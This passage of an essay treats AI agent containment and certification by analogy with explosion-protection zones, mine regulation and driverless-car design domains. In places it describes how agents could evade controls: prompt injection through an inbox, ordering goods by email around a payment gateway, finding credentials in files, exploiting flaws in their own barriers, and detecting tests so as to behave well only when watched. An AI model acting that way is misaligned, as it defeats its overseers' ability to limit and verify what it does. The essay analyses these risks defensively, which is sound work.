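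The agency also recommended giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. In the purchasing example, if the credential expired every evening and someone had to renew it, the agent could not keep spending over Easter. If the controls worked, it could spend only Thursday's £5,000. But short-lived credentials are most useful against slow losses, because if the daily limit failed, the agent could empty the account in minutes, before a credential that lasts a few hours expired.

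Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommended several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. The checks matter because a failed control, like a shorted resistor, can go unnoticed. If someone switches off an agent's daily limit, the change has no visible effect until the agent goes over that limit.

In earlier, firmer guidance from May 2026, the NCSC told organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot contain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC expected agents to be most useful for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, the manufacturer may be able to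 use a standing order for gloves instead of an agent.

Canada's national AI safety institute has published advice on containing AI agents. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, researchers from the university and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, wrote it as a playbook for stopping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk. This makes sense for financial losses, because a loss that ruins one company may barely affect another. It works less well for harm to outsiders, since two companies that supply drinking water should not accept different risks of poisoning people.

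American agencies treat containment as part of preparing for incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents, which the agencies say may also apply to companies that deploy them. The list begins with technical controls, and the seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. The agencies' definition of a control incident covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Whether someone gave the instruction is useful for investigators to know, but a payment limit has to work whether or not anyone did.

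### The operating envelope in AI-GRACE

*AI-GRACE* comes closest to a full specification of what an agent may do. Cuneo and colleagues observe that the same language model can support an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them, so evaluating the model alone cannot justify either deployment. Their method produces an "Agent Operating Envelope", which sets out the actions the agent may and may not take, the accounts, data, tools and counterparties it may deal with, the approvals it needs, its budgets, how long its authority lasts, and when someone must step in or revoke that authority.

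A five-level scale then summarises how independently the agent may act:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Find, summarise and present information |
| 1 | Recommend an action, which a person then decides on and performs |
| 2 | Take consequential actions, with a person approving each one |
| 3 | Take a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval |
| 4 | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision |

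An agent's level does not measure its risk, as Cuneo and colleagues point out. The purchasing agent would be at level 3 both before and after the redesign, even though the redesign cuts the worst loss with two failures from £300,000 to £15,000.

The paper's fictional bank wants an assistant that explains customers' bills and pays them. Each payment would need the customer's approval, which puts the assistant at level 2. The customer reviews the details in the bank's own interface, so the agent cannot show one amount and submit another. The approval is tied to the exact account, payee, amount, currency and date. If any of these changes afterwards, the payment system must reject the payment and ask for a new approval. If the connection times out after a payment has gone through, an automatic retry could pay the bill twice, so the system must find out what happened before anyone tries again.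 The agent's statement that it has sent the money doesn't count until the bank's record confirms it.

This design could stop many wrong payments at the gateway, but it involves a lot of work. Although the bank already has suitable payment services, Cuneo and colleagues conclude that it should authorise only engineering and testing for now, because nobody has yet shown that the services work safely with the assistant.

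However, an envelope only describes what happens while its limits hold. Cuneo and colleagues plan tests for particular failures, such as tampering with an approval or losing monitoring data, but their banking example doesn't calculate the harm that remains after two controls fail. An assessor could calculate this by removing each pair of limits in turn, as in the purchasing example. Cuneo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has validated the method empirically, so it is unclear whether it leads to better decisions.

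### How much a human approval is worth

Many of these schemes rely on a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission at each turn, and the company's usage data showed that they approved roughly 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user refuses 70. A careful user might refuse all 10 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. A user who refused 70 at random would stop an average of only 0.7 harmful requests. Both would approve 93 per cent. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to plant harmful requests and count how many each user refused.

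Until someone does this for a particular group of users, an assessor shouldn't treat their approval as a protective component. If they approve 93 per cent of requests without reading them, a harmful request has a 93 per cent chance of getting through. A second, independent approver with the same habits reduces this only to 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86 per cent. It would be safer to treat approval like a gap on a circuit board that is too narrow, which is assumed to fail without using up a countable fault.

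Anthropic has since built an "auto mode" that approves safer actions itself, so that users see fewer requests. But the company acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will occasionally miss something. For example, if a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. Such a filter makes harm less frequent but does not make the worst case less severe.

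For this reason Anthropic also uses containment, which restricts what the agent can do, for example with sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one). These work whether or not the user is paying attention, as long as the software that enforces them has no security flaws.

### Where the translation breaks down

An engineer can look up the current that ignites methane, which is the same in every mine, but there is no equivalent value to look up for an agent's permissions. The owners in the purchasing example chose the figure of £20,000, and other owners might have chosen £2,000 or £200,000. For a leak of medical records, it isn't clear what unit to measure the harm in.

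Companies already limit their employees' authority without a curve, though. A new buyer may be allowed to sign for £1,000 and a department head for £50,000. The company bases these figures on what it can afford to lose and on experience. An agent's limits could start from the same figures and then be reduced, because an agent can place hundreds of orders in an hour. This is reasonable when the company itself bears the loss, but when customers or neighbours bear it, someone else has to set the limit, much as MSHA sets the energy limit for mines.

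The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, and a company could raise the limits a little after each period without a loss. But such a period is good evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure, as Cuneo and colleagues point out. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Even with perfect detection, six months without a loss is little evidence of what happens when two controls fail, if they never failed in that time.

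The harm from small permitted actions can also add up, whereas a weak spark in a mine that fails to ignite the gas soon loses its energy and adds nothing to the next spark. An agent that may send out 50 customer records a day, each for a legitimate reason, could leak all the records of a company with 12,000 customers in 240 days. Harm can add up across agents too, since 20 purchasing agents with £15,000 each together put £300,000 at risk.

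The remedy is to limit totals as well as single actions, over long periods and across all of a company's agents together. MSHA similarly assesses all the connected units of a system as one. Cuneo and colleagues also want the decision to deploy an agent to cover simultaneous actions, their order and the total exposure. Their example is an agent that invests a customer's money and must not use up the cash set aside for an approved bill. Limits on totals work well for money and numbers of records, but badly when the harm comes from a combination, such as two individually harmless documents that together reveal who a patient is.

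An agent can also do harm through messages, which a gateway can count but can hardly judge. Suppose the purchasing agent, which has a £15,000 account, can also send email. It could write to an approved supplier, "Please send 400 drills, we will pay in 30 days." The supplier knows the company and ships the drills. No payment has passed through the gateway, yet the company may owe far more than £15,000. Similarly, a designer who looks only at the battery in a mine alarm can overlook the energy from its piezoelectric crystal.

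In this case the owners can close the gap by letting the agent place orders only through a form with fixed fields, which the gateway can check, and by telling suppliers in writing that an order is valid only with payment. But these measures don't help when the agent's job is to produce text. An agent with only level 1 permissions could advise a factory manager that a relief valve is unnecessary, and the manager could then remove it. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations can have serious effects even if the agent takes no action itself, and that an accurate answer may still be manipulative or unsuitable.

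The best available way to limit harm from an agent's advice is to restrict who receives it and require an independent check before anyone acts on it. For the valve, an engineer who has not seen the agent's recommendation could do a separate calculation. Such a check limits the harm from one kind of advice in one workplace. No comparable limit is foreseeable for an agent that gives general advice to the public, so people have to rely on evidence that the advice is good.

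The last problem is how to count faults. In the purchasing example, the payment cap, daily limit and supplier list are all in the same gateway, so a faulty software update that makes the gateway approve everything would disable all three. MSHA's rules count a breakdown and any others it causes as a single fault. The original design could therefore lose £300,000 after one fault, which makes it less safe than the table above suggests.

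Controls that share even a small part of their software are much more likely to fail together. Suppose each of three controls is out of action on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three are out on one day in a million. If a tenth of each control's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, they are all out on at least one day in 1,000.

At least one limit should not depend on the gateway. In the redesign, the other bank refuses payments beyond the balance whatever the gateway does, so the worst loss stays at £15,000. The NCSC similarly advises separating the agent, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model where possible. Full independence is hard to achieve because two controls from different suppliers may still use the same cloud provider or login system. The assessor also has to allow for agents finding flaws in their own barriers,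 a risk that doesn't arise with the resistors used in explosion protection.

### Staying within the limits and doing the job badly

Even a perfect limit on harm doesn't make an agent do its job, because the agent needs no permission to leave work unfinished. For example, a gateway that can block the agent's payments cannot make the agent request a payment that the company needs.

The purchasing agent, for example, might always choose the most expensive approved supplier, or keep putting off an order for a replacement gas alarm, without ever exceeding the daily limit or overdrawing the account. In some places, doing too little can cause severe harm. An agent that controls chlorine at a waterworks can make people ill by adding too little, so the gateway there needs to enforce a minimum dose as well as a maximum, and a conventional controller needs to take over if the agent stops responding.

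Intrinsic safety has the same gap. A gas detector that cannot ignite methane may also be unable to detect it, but an assessor who calculated only the energy in its circuits would still pass it. Miners need a separate test with real gas to show that the detector works.

The equivalent for agents is a test of the work itself. The manufacturer could give a human buyer a sample of the agent's shopping lists and compare the prices, the delivery times and what each left out. This works only if the agent cannot tell which of its orders are in the sample.

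## Certifying an agent for a zone

A limit on the harm an agent can do is of little use to a customer who can't tell whether the agent has one. In explosion protection, site operators can learn from the manufacturer's certificate whether equipment has such a limit.

### How equipment gets its certificate

Manufacturers follow the European Union's *Directive 2014/34/EU* (2014), which sorts equipment into categories by how well it must stay safe when things go wrong. Employers follow *Directive 1999/92/EC* (1999), which requires them to classify their sites, record the zones in an explosion protection document and choose equipment of a suitable category. The IEC's international standards use protection levels instead of categories. For gas, the levels are Ga, Gb and Gc.

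| Category | Protection level | Zones | When the equipment must stay safe | Who examines an electrical design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ga | 0, 1 and 2 | After two independent faults, or after one means of protection fails and a second takes over | Independent body |
| 2 | Gb | 1 and 2 | During frequent disturbances and the faults one normally has to expect | Independent body |
| 3 | Gc | 2 | In normal operation | Manufacturer |

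An employer can depart from this matching if the explosion protection document sets a different rule based on a risk assessment. For example, a cautious employer might require category 1 equipment in a Zone 1 area beside a crowded workshop.

The independent bodies are called notified bodies, because national governments authorise them and notify the European Commission. A notified body examines the drawings, the manufacturer's risk analysis and a specimen of the complete product. It may not design, sell, install or use the products it assesses, or advise their makers as a consultant. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on the results of their assessments or on how many they carry out. The manufacturer chooses the body but may apply to only one, and the bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse. These rules make it harder for a manufacturer to try one body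 after another until one agrees.

A good specimen doesn't prove that the factory will build later units the same way. For category 1, the manufacturer must therefore either have its products verified against the approved type or run a quality system that a notified body has approved. If it runs a quality system, the notified body audits the factory periodically and may also visit unannounced and test products.

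The certificate can set conditions, such as a maximum air temperature. If the manufacturer changes the design in a way that could affect safety or those conditions, it must tell the notified body and get an addition to the certificate. An importer or distributor who makes such a change takes on all the manufacturer's duties.

### Reading the mark

A pressure transmitter for the inside of a fuel tank might carry the mark **II 1 G Ex ia IIC T4 Ga**, which is a common one for intrinsically safe instruments. Each part answers a separate question:

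- II: the equipment is for places other than mines.
- 1 G: it is in category 1, for gas. For dust, the letter would be D.
- Ex ia: its protection is intrinsic safety at the strictest level.
- IIC: it is suitable for the gases that sparks ignite most easily, such as hydrogen.
- T4: its surface stays at or below 135 °C.
- Ga: it has the highest protection level for gas.

The room with hydrogen and tetrahydrofuran needed equipment marked IIC and T3. This transmitter may go there whatever the room's zone, since T4 is stricter than T3. A transmitter marked IIB T6 would run even cooler, but the electrician would have to refuse it, because a better temperature class doesn't make up for a gas group that excludes hydrogen.

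### Matching an agent to a place

The same rule would work for agents. Suppose that a place has a demand *d* on each axis of its classification and an agent's certificate has a rating *c* on the same axis, with higher numbers meaning stricter. Then:

admit the agent only if *c* ≥ *d* on every axis

The certificate must also list every action that the place's credential allows. For example, the water company might be considering two places for its agent that archives old documents.

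| What the rule compares | Agent's certificate | Billing records | Complaints inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone for critical harm | Up to Zone 0 | Zone 1 | Non-hazardous |
| Zone for major harm | Up to Zone 1 | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Who writes the text it reads | Staff only | Staff only | Anyone |
| Actions | Read, edit, archive | Read, archive | Read, archive |
| Decision | | Admit | Refuse |

The matching rule keeps the agent out of the inbox because nobody has certified it to read text from strangers, who could use a prompt injection to make it archive a report of contaminated water. A scheme that added up points would probably let the agent in, because the inbox is the milder place by both measures of harm.

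A computer can apply this rule quickly, without judging how dangerous a particular combination is, though the result may seem overcautious for an agent that can only read and archive. The company could also change the place, for example by letting the agent see only the date and account number of each complaint. Or, like the European employers, it could write a risk assessment that justifies an exception.

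The equipment categories also apply to agents if a fault means a failure of the controls around the agent, and the agent's own wrong decisions count as normal operation. The purchasing agent's original design kept the worst loss within the owners' limit when every control worked, but not when the daily limit failed, so the agent would qualify for category 3 at best. The redesign kept the loss within the owners' limit even if any two controls failed, which would meet the fault requirement for category 1. The certificate would be conditional on staff checking the payments before each top-up and on the agent having no email account through which it could order goods on credit.

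### Autonomy certificates

The closest published equivalent of such a certificate is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate each with the same agent and task, a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

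| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles such as a missing password, or for approval of consequential actions |
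| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its operating environment. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent with only a calculator may work unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools may stop often to ask.

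This is convincing when software outside the model enforces the level. If a gateway holds back every payment until the user approves it, the agent is at level 4 for payments however capable it is. But if the developer only instructs the agent to ask before consequential actions, the level depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this may be hard to do reliably. The certificate is then a prediction about the model's judgement, so capability and environment matter again.

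The proposed certificate states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. An outside body then runs its own private tests. If the developer changes the tools or moves the agent to a different environment, it must renew the certificate, though the body may speed up renewal for minor changes.

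Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by giving it tasks with no help, then adding help until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5. This test could mislead a site operator, because an agent that never asks for help and gets half its tasks wrong would not reach level 5, although it acts without supervision and may be more dangerous than one that succeeds.

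Like the levels in *AI-GRACE*, these levels leave out the harm an agent can do. The unattended calculator is at level 5 even though it is harmless. A site could add autonomy to the matching rule as another axis, but autonomy can't replace the other axes.

### A pass mark for agents

The certificate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) comes closer to certifying an agent for a zone. It starts from an "operational envelope" that states the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, legal constraints and level of autonomy. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial firm may flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but may not approve loans or make trades, and must never tell customers that it has reported them.

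Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its laws, and a second AI model judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of the scenarios is approved. If it passes between 80 and 95 per cent, a person must review it before it goes into use, and if it passes fewer than 80 per cent, the system blocks it. A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the agent's code, model and industry description, so changing any of them invalidates it. The proposed gate would enforce the verdict only in live systems, not in development or staging, which amounts to a simple two-zone scheme.

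Tuan and Sanyal show why such tests are useful with a case from a Vietnamese bank. The bank ran an agent that screened new customers in "shadow mode", where its decisions had no effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The tests showed that the cause was a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An assessor who looked only at the model would have missed this error, which was in the software around it.

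Their pilot study mostly measured how good the tests were. They generated 1,800 scenarios for fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 legal requirements in the United States and Vietnam.

| How the software wrote the tests | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults caught when run |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's role and industry alone | 41% | 48% |
| From a set of imagined users | 33% | 53% |
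| From passages of text about the industry | 45% | 57% |
| From the structured description | 48% | 40% |

The structured description covered significantly more of the law than imagined users did, but its lead over the other two methods could be chance. It still covered only about half of the requirements, while the design requires 95 per cent. It also caught the fewest planted faults, although this pattern did not hold when Tuan and Sanyal repeated the experiment with two other models. No agent in the pilot reached the 95 per cent pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal describe their thresholds as illustrative and have not yet compared them with accidents in real use. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, which gives him an interest in the method's success.

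The pass mark is a bigger problem for hazardous places. An agent could fail 50 scenarios in 1,000 and still be approved, even if all 50 involved sending customers' data to strangers. A circuit fails MSHA's spark test if it causes a single ignition. A certificate for agents would need a similar rule for severe harm, with an average score only for lesser mistakes.

### What the certificate covers

A notified body examines the complete product, and there are good reasons to examine agents the same way. The model, its instructions, its tools and the gateway all affect what happens. The bank's error with accents, for example, did not come from the model's weights.

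The European rules have a category, the component, for parts comparable to a model. A component is essential to safety but has no function on its own. Its manufacturer issues a written statement of its characteristics and how to build it into equipment safely, but the finished equipment still needs its own assessment. A model developer could similarly publish test results and known weaknesses for the assessor of a complete agent to use.

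Certifying every complete agent separately would be a lot of work, because 10 models, 20 sets of tools and 50 sets of instructions can be combined into 10,000 agents. Many companies also write their own instructions for agents they buy. Under the European rule for distributors, a seller whose new instructions could affect safety would count as the manufacturer and have to get the changed agent assessed.

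Copies of a model are easier to check than factory-made equipment, because a computer can confirm within seconds that two copies are identical, while two pressure gauges always differ slightly. But this check requires the model's files, so a company that uses a model over the internet depends on the provider to keep the certified version available and to announce any change.

Identical copies of an agent can behave differently. Tuan and Sanyal note that the same agent can give different outputs for the same message. One successful run therefore shows that the agent can behave well in a situation, but not that it always will.

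### Three million clean runs

Suppose a certificate must show, from tests alone, that an agent takes a harmful action less than once in a million runs. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence requires about three million runs with no harmful action. If one occurs, the assessor needs about 4.7 million runs in total. A clean record over 1,800 runs would show only that the rate is below about one in 600, at the same confidence.

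Even a rate of one harmful action per million tasks may be too high. At that rate, an agent that performs 10,000 such tasks a day would take between three and four harmful actions a year.

If each run takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent would finish three million in 50 hours, but checking the runs is harder. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 250,000 hours, or nearly 150 working years. An AI judge would be much faster, but if it missed half of the harmful actions, the assessor would need six million clean runs to establish the same limit. If the model were then updated, the old runs would not be direct evidence about the new version.

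The runs must also represent the agent's real work, which is the hardest condition to meet. An attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure, so an agent that fails on one web page in ten million may fail every time someone sends it that page. The failure rate in the tests is then almost useless for predicting the rate under attack.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. A resistor can't do this, but some certified products have. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. If an agent always detects tests and never does harm in them, but does harm once in 1,000 real tasks, three million clean test runs are no better evidence of its safety than ten. An assessor can make the tests more realistic, or sample real work without the agent's knowledge, but can't easily prove that the agent hasn't noticed.

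### Certifying the gateway

Certifying the gateway avoids most of these problems, because the gateway's rules can be short enough for a person to read. An assessor can check a daily limit of £5,000 without predicting what the model will do, by inspecting the code that adds up the payments and testing the cases most likely to break it. These include a payment that goes one penny over the limit, two payments that arrive at the same instant, a change to the clock at midnight and a lost connection to the record of earlier payments.

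The certificate would also stay valid when the developer updates the model, as long as the gateway doesn't change and still holds the only credentials. One certified gateway could serve all 10,000 agents in the example above. The matching rule would also become more lenient. The operator wouldn't have to refuse an agent just because strangers can write to it, if the gateway keeps the harm acceptable whatever the agent reads.

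For explosion protection, the European Union requires safety devices to work independently of the devices that control normal operation. Guidance from INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, adds that the two can't be the same device, though they may share an enclosure. For an agent, this would rule out a spending limit that the agent's own program enforces. The agent also must not be able to edit the gateway's settings.

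The European rules are stricter than this on one point, because they generally require safety switching to act directly, without a software command in between. An agent's gateway is usually entirely software, so where the stakes are high enough, the last limit should be physical if possible. For example, a waterworks could fit a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, so that no flaw in the gateway could cause an overdose.

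A gateway certificate also doesn't cover what the gateway doesn't control, such as bad advice or unfinished work. Customers still need behavioural tests for those, despite the tests' weaknesses. It would be sensible to admit agents to the most hazardous zones based only on limits that someone has inspected, and to use behavioural tests to choose between agents whose worst case is already tolerable.

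### Who could issue the certificates

As of early December 2026, AI agents have no equivalent of a notified body, though several schemes would create outside assessors of AI companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

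Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are also not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before there is an agreed minimum to check against. They will be auditing companies that develop models, so a water company could learn from a good audit that a developer is careful, but not whether a particular agent may work in its billing records.

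The US government also reviews some models itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that a voluntary framework for these reviews came out of a White House meeting in August. Private rules may help the government and the developers, but a site operator can't match an agent to a zone without knowing what the agent passed.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress, which Politico published in October, would create independent evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

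Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The European rules for notified bodies similarly prevent assessors' pay from depending on the results or the number of assessments. The second restriction matters because an evaluator paid for each job may go easy on a customer to be hired again. European governments may authorise only bodies that meet the requirements for competence and independence, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation of any that stop meeting them.

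The draft targets much larger disasters than most zones would. Bot Mutiny reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An agent that could wipe out one company's customer records would fall far below this threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic will rewrite part of it after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also includes independent verification.

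Work on technical standards is closer to what zones would need. Tuan and Sanyal report that NIST, the American standards agency, began an initiative in February 2026 on agent identity, security and interoperability. An identity standard could let a site's computers confirm which agent is requesting a credential and whether a certificate belongs to it. But Tuan and Sanyal found no standards for business agents equivalent to those that govern software in aircraft, cars and medical devices.

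Feng and colleagues suggest that government institutes, non-profit organisations or companies could issue certificates. Any of these might work if it were independent and applied a published standard. To limit the work, developers could assess their own agents for mild zones, with an outside body required only for the stricter ones, an approach based on the European categories. Without a published standard, a company can still inspect its own gateways and match its agents to its own zones, but its certificates will mean little to anyone else.

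## What happens when the agent moves or the place changes

Matching a certificate to a zone is easy for a pressure gauge because the gauge stays in one place. But vehicles drive from one zone into another, and some zones exist only while a job is under way, so industry has extra rules for both cases. Agents will need such rules even more, since an agent can reach a new system in less than a second.

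### Vehicles, tankers and permits

An ordinary van contains many possible ignition sources, including wiring, exhaust, hot brakes and static electricity. HSE therefore expects site rules to state clearly where normal road vehicles may go. Manufacturers can build diesel and electric lift trucks for use in zones, but HSE knew of no specification for petrol vehicles and doubted that anyone could build a suitable one economically. Some suppliers sold vehicles with a gas detector that shuts off the engine. The suppliers did not claim that these vehicles met the European equipment rules, and suggested using them only where the risk was remote.

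Some zones are temporary. While a road tanker is loading or unloading flammable liquid, the area around it may be hazardous, but the hazard should be gone once the transfer is complete. The driver may then start the engine in the same spot, although doing so during the transfer could have caused an explosion.

Maintenance often requires uncertified equipment, such as a crane. HSE accepts that the operator may suspend the normal zones if proper controls and isolation of the plant allow it. The operator does this through written instructions or a permit to work, a document that authorises a particular job for a limited time and lists the precautions. For work that makes sparks, the precautions typically include extra ventilation, portable gas detectors and filling sections of the plant with a gas that cannot burn. With these in place, there should be nothing for a spark from the crane to ignite,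 although the crane is as likely to make one as before.

The zones need to be reassessed after a permanent change to the plant. HSE's example is a new wall that blocks the natural ventilation of the plant next to it. Even if the pumps leak no more than before, the gas now lingers, so the old zone drawing is wrong.

### Queensland's coal mines

A coal mine changes faster than a refinery because miners keep cutting into new coal that releases gas. Queensland's *Coal Mining Safety and Health Regulation 2017* requires each underground mine to assess the risk and sort its workings into explosion risk zones (ERZs) and negligible explosion risk zones (NERZs). The zones depend mainly on the concentration of methane in the general air.

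| Zone | Methane | Included whatever the reading |
|---|---|---|
| ERZ0 | Over 2% | Parts of the mine that workers are sealing off |
| ERZ1 | 0.5% to 2% | Most places where miners cut coal, drill into the seam or repair gas drainage pipes; poorly ventilated places; the air routes leading away from all of these |
| NERZ | Under 0.5% | Flooded parts |

If methane rises above 2 per cent in any part of the mine, that part immediately becomes an ERZ0, without anyone having to redraw a plan.

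The mine manager must put up signs on the routes that people or machines use to enter a stricter zone. A plan at the surface shows the boundaries, for example with coloured pins, and the manager must have it updated at the end of each shift. If a boundary moves temporarily, the sign can stay in place as long as someone controls who and what enters the affected zone.

A plan that people update once a shift can be hours out of date, so the regulation also requires automatic detectors at certain boundaries and on many machines.

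| Where the detector is | Warning | Power or engine off |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between a NERZ and an ERZ1, where fresh air flows in | 0.25% | 0.5%, for equipment on both sides that is not intrinsically safe |
| Vehicle without explosion protection | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Explosion-protected diesel loader | 1% | 1.25% |
| Longwall shearer, which cuts coal along a long face | 1% | 1.25% for the cutters, 2% for the whole machine |
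| Continuous miner with one detector | 1% | 2% |

At 2.5 per cent, the law treats a ventilated part of the mine as dangerous, and people have to leave.

The limits depend on the equipment as well as the place. A vehicle without explosion protection has to stop at a quarter of the gas concentration in which a continuous mining machine may work. The power cut-off at the boundary does not apply to intrinsically safe equipment, so miners can keep radios and gas detectors of this type on when everything else loses power.

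The main fan that draws air out of the mine is another exception. Its methane detector must set off an alarm, but the regulation doesn't require it to stop the fan. This makes sense, because stopping the fan would let more methane build up.

A broken detector counts as a warning, so a machine must shut down if its only detector fails. This could strand the machine in a bad place, so the mine may temporarily override the detector to move it out, but only if methane stays below 1.25 per cent and someone monitors the gas continuously with a portable detector. The mine must record the day and time of each automatic power cut and keep the record for seven years.

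### Driverless cars

Driverless cars already need authorisation for particular places. A car's operational design domain (ODD) sets out the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developer designed it. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Cruise to run a commercial service without drivers on surface streets in parts of San Francisco. The cars could operate only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in nothing worse than light rain or fog.

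To set an ODD, developers choose the operating conditions, work out which situations within them matter most for safety, and test the vehicle in those situations. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot tested in a mapped warehouse aisle with the expected lighting, floor and traffic. Those tests don't show that the robot can work in a loading dock. To extend the ODD to the dock, the developer may need to add sensors, provide human supervision or run new tests.

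A car can stay within its geographical limits by comparing its position with a stored map and refusing to plan a route beyond the edge. Fog that is too thick or dirt that blocks a camera is harder to detect, because the car has to infer it from its sensors. A car can also leave its ODD while parked, if fog comes in.

What happens next depends on the level of automation. With a Level 2 system, such as one that steers and brakes on a motorway, the driver remains responsible. A Level 4 car has to stay within its ODD and perform its own fallback, usually by pulling over or stopping. Exponent recommends that physical AI systems move to a safe state as they approach a limit, much as Queensland's detectors give a warning before they cut the power.

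A fallback can do harm, as it did with a Cruise car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misread the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it added to her injuries.

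The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In August it had told Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, so the authorities could restrict an authorisation before withdrawing it. But the suspension came 22 days after the accident, and one reason for the delay was a dispute over evidence. The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. An operator who relies on an agent's developer for records of the agent's actions could face a similar delay.

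Fallbacks can also fail when many cars need them at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Dozens of stopped cars can block a city's junctions, even if one would only be a nuisance. A company whose agents all hand over to the same three employees should expect similar trouble.

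Waymo's crash record inside the permitted areas is nevertheless good. In a 2025 analysis, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars' crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The analysis covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

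The figures are weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers have roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles and would be expected to have only 0.7 in 56.7 million miles. The figures also apply only to the kinds of road and weather in which the cars drove, so a good record in Phoenix supports a certificate for Phoenix much more strongly than one for Oslo in January.

### How an agent changes zone without moving

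A map can show whether a car is inside the boundary, but an agent's position is more like the set of things it can affect, which may grow during a task.

The simplest way for an agent to move into another zone is to gain a credential. Developers sometimes leave passwords and keys in program files, where an agent with read-only access can find and use them. A folder that contains a key to the live database should therefore be classified at least as strictly as the database itself, even if everything else in the folder is harmless.

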